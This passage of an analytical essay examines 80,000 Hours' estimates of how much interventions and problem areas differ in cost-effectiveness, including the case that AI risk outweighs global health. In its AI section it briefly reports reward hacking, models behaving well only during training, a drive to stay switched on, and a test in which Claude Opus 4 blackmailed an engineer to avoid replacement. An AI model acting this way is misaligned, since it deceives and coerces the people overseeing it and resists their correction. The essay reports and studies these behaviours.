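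80,000 Hours replies that nobody can avoid judgement calls, because even perfect trial data would capture only some of an action's short-term effects. It thinks a minority of its readers should specialise in the data-driven approach rather than the hits-based one. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses both. Coefficient Giving believes its best hits-based grants in global health do more good than its best data-driven ones, but it can't find enough of these hits-based grants to spend its whole budget. It acknowledges that its estimates for such grants depend on assumptions about how often policy work succeeds and how long the effects last.

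### The case for a larger figure

When Todd announced the review online, a commenter objected that it understated the choices open to a funder. A climate donor can fund advocacy instead of direct emissions cuts, and can favor advocacy for policies that speed up clean technology over policies with only immediate effects. The commenter argued that the gains from these choices multiply, so the best combinations could be much more than 10 times as good as the mean. Todd's climate data mostly cover direct ways of cutting emissions, which the commenter thought made them a poor guide to a donor's actual options.

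An example in Todd's review supports this view. Founders Pledge, which researches charities, estimated that giving $1,000 to its top climate charity would avert 100 tonnes of emissions. That is 250 times the median of the personal actions it compared, such as changes in travel and diet. Todd left the donation out of his figures for those actions. But the 100 tonnes is an estimate for a hits-based option, so it is especially likely to fall when studied more closely.

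Todd agreed that his data leave out research and advocacy, but answered that each added multiplier brings another chance of failure. If advocacy and the policy it promotes could each multiply a donor's impact by 10, but each had a 30 percent chance of working and otherwise achieved nothing, together they would multiply the donor's expected impact by 9 instead of 100.

He also pointed out that even a donor who could pick the top 1 percent of interventions with certainty would achieve at most about 100 times the mean. Todd doubts that anyone can pick so well in most areas. In advocacy especially, he thinks there is usually more than a 1 percent chance of choosing something harmful. His argument therefore depends on how well people can recognise the best interventions in advance.

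Todd granted that a large multiplier on top of the tenfold gap in the data might bring the total difference to 1,000 times, but he expected regression to the mean to reduce it to about 100. He thought even that was optimistic and kept his best estimate at 10, with a range of 3 to 100. The commenter accepted that regression and the limits on selection would reduce the figure, but still thought data on direct interventions offered little information about most funding decisions. Neither had a dataset of hits-based projects that could resolve the disagreement.

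The expert survey that Todd cited in 2021 also points to a higher figure than his. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) asked 45 experts how many times more cost-effective the best charity helping the world's poorest people is than an average one. The median answer was 100, with the middle half of answers between 14 and 200 and the full range from 1.96 to 450,000.

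Todd gives several reasons why the experts' figure need not contradict his estimate. The experts were asked about the single best charity, while his figure is for the top 2.5 percent. The question did not define "average", and he thinks many of them would have taken it to mean the median. In a distribution like DCP2's, 100 times the median is only about 22 times the mean. They may also have been thinking of past results, without allowing for regression to the mean. Still, Todd says it would be reasonable to trust the experts' figure over his own, since he is not an expert in global health.

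The survey is weak evidence for any precise number, because the experts disagreed widely and Caviola and colleagues had warned them that the question might be underspecified. But the number donors hear affects what they say they would do. In another of the team's experiments, 56 percent of people told that the best charities were 100 times as effective as the average chose to give a whole hypothetical donation to the better of two charities, compared with 38 percent of people told that the ratio was 1.5.

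### The case for a smaller figure

Tomasik thinks charities within a field probably differ by less than a factor of about 5. He is comparing the expected effect of an extra donation, as judged by someone who has studied the charities for years. He argues that side effects narrow the gaps, because a charity that does 1,000 times as much good as another on its main measure is unlikely to also be 1,000 times better at training staff, improving research and inspiring other donors. In his invented example, adding three such effects reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 147. Side effects would have to be much larger relative to the main effect to reduce it to 5.

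Tomasik also argues that an outstanding charity can usually find other donors, so a particular person's gift makes less difference. The example of malaria nets suggests that finding them can take a long time. Effective altruists have recommended nets since 2009, yet GiveWell estimated in 2026 that about 16 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have no mass distribution of nets between 2027 and 2029 without its grant. But the grant also gives some support to Tomasik's point. It will pay for up to 92 million nets, of which GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional, partly because another funder would have bought and delivered some anyway.

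Tomasik also expects people and ideas to move between projects. If 5 percent of the people who join a less useful campaign later move to a better one, recruiting for the first should be about 5 percent as valuable as recruiting for the second, even if the first achieves nothing else. Recruiting for the better campaign would then be at most about 20 times as valuable. This movement matters less for malaria nets or surgery, where most of the benefit goes directly to patients.

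Tomasik and Todd disagree less about measurable interventions than it appears from their figures. Tomasik has in mind charities that most people reasonably consider important, roughly the better half. That half averages about twice the overall mean, so Todd's range of 3 to 10 times the overall mean is 1.5 to 5 times the average of the better half. They disagree more about research and advocacy, where Todd expects larger differences and Tomasik expects side effects and other donors to narrow them.

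## Why Todd thinks the choice of problem matters more, and what follows for AI risk

Todd thinks people can gain more by choosing the right problem area than by choosing the right intervention within it. In his 2023 review for 80,000 Hours, he says that areas often differ in effectiveness by a factor of 100 or 1,000, even after he corrects for regression to the mean and other factors. Within an area, he estimates a factor of about 10.

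The two gains multiply. Suppose a donor moves to an area where the average dollar does 100 times as much good, then finds an intervention 10 times as good as the average there. The donor's money does 1,000 times as much good as the average dollar in the old area. If the average dollar in the new area did 1,000 times as much good instead of 100, the combined gain would be 10,000 times.

The review gives only a quick argument for this, that comparing across areas adds another large source of variation. That is a reason to expect interventions from many areas to vary more than interventions from one, but it doesn't show that the choice of area accounts for most of the variation.

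### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours makes its fuller case with a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. It has three factors: scale (how much good it would do to solve the problem), solvability (how much progress extra work would make) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already receives). Other writers call the first two importance and tractability. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the factors so that their product is cost-effectiveness, as *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out:

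good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel when the factors are multiplied. In an invented example, solving 1 percent of a problem saves 10,000 lives, a 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of the problem, and current spending is $100 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase, so it saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 1, or 1,000 lives. If others were already spending $10 billion a year, the same $1 million would be a 0.01 percent increase and would save 10 lives.

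This assumes that a 1 percent increase in resources achieves as much on a crowded problem as on a neglected one. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* defends roughly that assumption, arguing that returns are approximately logarithmic, so each doubling of resources produces roughly the same progress. An extra dollar would then achieve 100 times as much on a problem with a hundredth of the funding. If progress grew with the square root of resources instead, it would achieve only 10 times as much.

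The same article argues that some problems are over 100 times bigger than others and some over 100 times more neglected. Since the biggest are often the most neglected, this suggests differences of over 10,000 times. After considering counterarguments, 80,000 Hours recommends acting as if the difference were closer to 1,000 times.

Differences in solvability could offset some of this. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that solvability usually varies less than scale, but a hundredfold range could still cancel a hundredfold advantage in neglectedness. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns against multiplying an enormous scale by a solvability that is only assumed to be ordinary. For example, the way people eventually divide up resources in space may determine what happens to many galaxies, but anyone working on the question today may be able to influence only a tiny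 part of the outcome.

### Measured differences between problems

The review's data allow only a few comparisons between areas. The clearest is between health in poor countries and health in rich ones, which effective altruists usually treat as separate problems. Todd finds that the mean intervention in DCP2 is about 25 times as cost-effective as the mean in the British NICE data. Even the top 2.5 percent of the NICE interventions, at 15.4 years of healthy life per £1,000, are less cost-effective than the DCP2 mean of 23 DALYs per $1,000. He notes that the gap roughly matches the difference in incomes.

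But this comparison uses DCP2's original figures. GiveWell's recent estimates for its top programmes work out at only 5 to 9 DALYs per $1,000, which is below the top of the NICE list. This doesn't show that British public health offers better opportunities, because nobody has examined the best NICE estimates as closely as GiveWell has examined malaria nets. But the factor of 25 could change a lot if someone corrected both lists.

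In the Washington State data, school programmes return $27 per dollar on average and criminal justice programmes $6.80, a fourfold difference. The medians are much closer, at $7.80 and $4.80, so a few outstanding school programmes account for much of the gap. The top school programmes return 5.9 times as much per dollar as the average school programme. So between these two areas, the choice of programme mattered at least as much as the choice of problem.

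Comparing health with social policy requires putting a dollar value on health. If averting a DALY is worth $2,500, a typical figure in development economics, DCP2's mean intervention returns $57.50 per dollar. That is 2.6 times the $22 average for the Washington State policies. If a dollar is also worth 20 times as much to someone in a very poor country as to an American, the ratio rises to about 50. Most of that difference comes from a judgement about how much more money is worth to poorer people.

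None of these comparisons reaches 100, and no dataset in the review includes an intervention on AI.

### The hundredfold gain in Todd's 2026 book

Todd's 2026 book *80,000 Hours* has a chapter on choosing problems, which 80,000 Hours published online as *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. There he still reports that the best DCP2 intervention did 15,000 times as much good as the worst, but he calls the result perhaps suspiciously astonishing and mentions the errors behind it. He adds that the top interventions stayed at the top after correction, though deworming stayed there mainly because of its possible effect on later incomes.

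The chapter's main calculation multiplies two factors and doesn't use the 15,000. Todd estimates that people at the US poverty line are about 20 times as rich as the world's poorest 800 million, who live on around $1,000 a year. Happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar should do about 20 times as much for the poorer group. He then multiplies by 5 for choosing one of the best interventions within global health, which gives 100. GiveWell's 2018 figures implied a larger factor, because $900 spent on deworming could do as much good as $11,300 in cash transfers, but Todd uses 5 to be cautious.

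This hundredfold gain compares one of the best programmes in global health with a typical social programme in a rich country. Todd says in a note that the difference between the best programmes in each area would be closer to 20 times. So only a factor of about 20 comes from the choice of problem, and the remaining factor of 5 comes from the choice of intervention.

Todd checks the result against what governments pay. British and American agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, and he says GiveWell has found charities that can do it for $3,000, about 300 times less. GiveWell's figure for its current top programmes is $3,500 to $5,500, which lowers the ratio to about 180 to 290. However, the agencies' figure is closer to the most they will pay than to what they usually pay. For example, the mean NICE intervention produces a year of healthy life per £1,000, a twentieth of NICE's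 usual threshold of £20,000.

### From global health to AI

If moving to global health could multiply a person's impact by 100, Todd and his colleagues wondered whether another problem might be even more pressing. They looked first at factory farming and then at existential risks, and the evidence was different for each problem. Existential risks threaten to permanently destroy humanity's potential, through extinction or in some other way.

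| Step | What people have measured or counted | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Incomes, and the cost of saving a life | A dollar matters more to poorer people, and people count equally wherever they live |
| Factory farming | Animals killed, donations, and the results of campaigns | A judgement about how much animal suffering matters compared with human suffering |
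| Existential risk | Spending on climate change and pandemics | Future people matter, and there could be a great many of them; estimated chances of unprecedented disasters |
| AI risk | Rough numbers of staff and dollars, and tests of AI models | An estimated chance of catastrophe, and a guess at how far extra work would lower it |

Some of the evidence on animals is fairly concrete. One campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and Todd says it has spared around 1 billion chickens from cages, or about 12 per dollar. Donors give about $400 million a year to end factory farming, less than 1 percent of what Americans give to international development. But a donor can't work out from these figures how many chickens matter as much as one child.

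The next step in Todd's argument depends on how many people could live in the future. At one generation per century, 100 million years would hold a million generations. Todd asks readers to compare a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1 percent worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if everyone who might have lived afterwards counts too. He ranks engineered pandemics above climate change because they seem more likely to end civilisation and they receive less money.

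This ranking depends on longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd says that if he discounted the future as economists usually do, he could imagine working on climate change or pandemics.

Todd makes the chapter's case for AI in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. AI companies are trying to build systems that can complete long projects on their own. If such systems could do AI research, they could help build better ones, which would speed up the research again. Todd reports that experts see a 40 to 60 percent chance that this argument is broadly correct.

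He gives four reasons why people might lose control of such systems. Developers cannot write goals directly into a model and can only adjust it until its behaviour looks right. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. Training can also reward cheating, as when an OpenAI model was asked to speed up a program but slowed the computer's clock instead. Finally, a model that can detect when it is in training may behave well only until the training ends.

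Laboratory tests provide some evidence. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had access to emails saying that a new model would replace it and implying that an engineer was having an affair. Todd says that Claude blackmailed the engineer in 90 percent of cases and that people still debate why. Such a test shows that a model can behave this way in a contrived situation, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Todd relies on opinion for that. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was about 5 percent, which Todd thinks is too low. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

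### How Todd gets another factor of 100

80,000 Hours estimates that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as working on the best global health interventions. Todd starts with funding. If the two problems were equally large, returns were logarithmic, and AI risk received 1 percent as much money, extra work on AI risk would do 100 times as much good. He thinks AI risk is the larger problem, since a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is equivalent to 800 million deaths, even without counting future generations. But he also thinks it is harder to reduce, and that the estimates need correcting for regression to the mean. After weighing these considerations, he settles on 100.

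He also gives an estimate he considers low, which counts only people alive today. If 10,000 people could together lower the risk by 1 percent, they would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 each. He thinks this is perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by donating to global health throughout a career.

The 1 percent must mean one percentage point, because 80 million is 1 percent of the world's population. If the total risk is 10 percent, the group would have to remove a tenth of it. If the group removed only a hundredth, each member would save 800 lives, and the advantage over global health would fall from 20 times to 2. Nobody has data showing which fraction is closer to the truth.

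The commenter who thought Todd's figure for interventions was too low also argued that comparisons between whole problems depend on far more speculative numbers than comparisons between interventions. Todd agreed that estimated differences between problems should therefore shrink more, and said he had tried to allow for this but might not have gone far enough.

The earlier illustration of regression to the mean suggests that he hasn't. In that illustration, the best guess was the measured ratio raised to the power of the squared correlation between estimate and truth. 80,000 Hours reduces a 10,000-fold difference to 1,000, which implies a correlation of about 0.87. Todd's correction for interventions would fit correlations from 0.6 to 0.9, so 0.87 implies a relatively small correction, although he says problems need a larger one than interventions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000-fold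 difference would shrink to 10.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the very large values that people assign to reducing existential risk. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts that future people matter and that the risk is high, but argues that high risk makes preventing a catastrophe less valuable. If humanity survives this century but faces the same danger in every later one, it will probably not last long anyway.

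His simplest model assumes that every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving a risk of 20 percent is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2 percent, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

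The result changes if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century now, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The action is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries before the risk falls to 0.1 percent, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts 50 centuries. Thorstad finds little reason to expect a rapid fall to such a low level, but he sets aside the argument that AI itself could cause one. That argument matters greatly for Todd's case, since Todd sees advanced AI as a transition that will shape all later generations.

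In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risks. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. Allowing for a total existential risk of 20 percent per century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, and also assuming that the programme lowers the risk only in this century raises it to between $35,000 and $100,000. But the results vary widely with the inputs. With a total risk of 1 percent and the highest estimate of how often biological catastrophes occur, the programme costs $13 to $50 per year of life, which is better than global health. Thorstad also criticises such estimates for ignoring the possibility that the world's population will shrink.

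His example is not about AI, and the correction for other risks would matter less for AI if AI accounts for much of the total risk. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the paper's conclusions in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Todd's low estimate avoids much of the dispute because it doesn't count future generations.

Even Thorstad's simplest model allows a large advantage. If ten billion people are alive, a century contains a trillion years of life. Lowering a 20 percent risk by one percentage point is a relative cut of 5 percent, so it is worth 50 billion years of life, or 5 million for each of Todd's 10,000 people. Thorstad's criticism therefore weakens claims of astronomical value more than it weakens Todd's factor of 100, which depends more on whether 10,000 people could lower the risk that much.

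### Whether AI risk is still neglected

Todd's book estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control (safeguards that prevent disaster if they don't), based on a 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a higher figure of a few thousand, but it counts people working on the most important challenges from AI, which is a broader group. Answering a reader online, Todd said he was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment.

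The book compares annual spending of $1.7 trillion on welfare in the United States with $100 billion on climate change, $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion on AI alignment and control. The last three are order-of-magnitude estimates. They cover only government and grant funding, so the AI figure leaves out what AI companies spend on making their own models safe. Todd also excludes over $1 trillion of other climate finance, and says he used upper estimates for pandemics and AI.

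An older 80,000 Hours article put spending on alignment at under $100 million a year. If spending is now $1 billion and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does about a tenth as much good as it did then, unless the problem has become larger or easier to solve. AI risk is much less neglected than it was, though it still receives far less than climate change or global health. Some parts of the problem are still very neglected. For example, Todd says only tens of people work directly on preventing someone from using AI to seize power.

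### Choosing work within AI safety

Someone who decides to work on AI risk still has to choose an intervention, and the data-driven approach helps little with that choice. Researchers can compare malaria deaths in places with and without nets, but they can't observe a catastrophe that never happened or work out which project prevented it. Todd accepts that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on global health, pandemics or factory farming, and that people disagree radically about what to do. Some want to stop building generally capable AI, while others, many of them at AI companies, expect to solve the problem in the normal course of development.

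Todd favours a large investment in alignment and control research. If the problem can be solved, this gives the best chance of solving it in time. If it can't, people will find out sooner and have stronger grounds for a pause. He doesn't expect any one project to be enough, but hopes that many small improvements will add up. He also wants people to work on policy, communications and running organisations, partly so that developers put the research into practice. He thinks the right person could do even more good by working on a newer issue, such as the moral status of digital minds, which only a handful of people study.

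Progress on alignment could worsen another risk near the top of Todd's list, because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner would also be useful to an owner who wants to seize power. He therefore wants to preserve a balance of power between the major developers and make public whom their systems obey. *High risk, low reward* describes a similar problem with asteroid deflection, since technology that can steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.

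Even a modest chance of harm can greatly reduce a project's expected value. A project with a 20 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 10 percent chance of raising it by the same amount has half the expected value it would have with no chance of harm. Taking a job at a leading AI company is a practical example of a choice that could help or harm, and Todd discussed the arguments for and against it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026).

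Todd doesn't want everyone to work on AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that about half of its community should work on the top problems, 30 percent on secondary ones and 20 percent on a wide range of others, partly to find out whether the ranking is wrong. It once advised someone who could take a senior position in international development policy or start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. The senior position seemed to allow a contribution about 100 times as large, which matches the advantage Todd estimates for AI risk over global health. It also suited the person better, so 80,000 Hours recommended international development.
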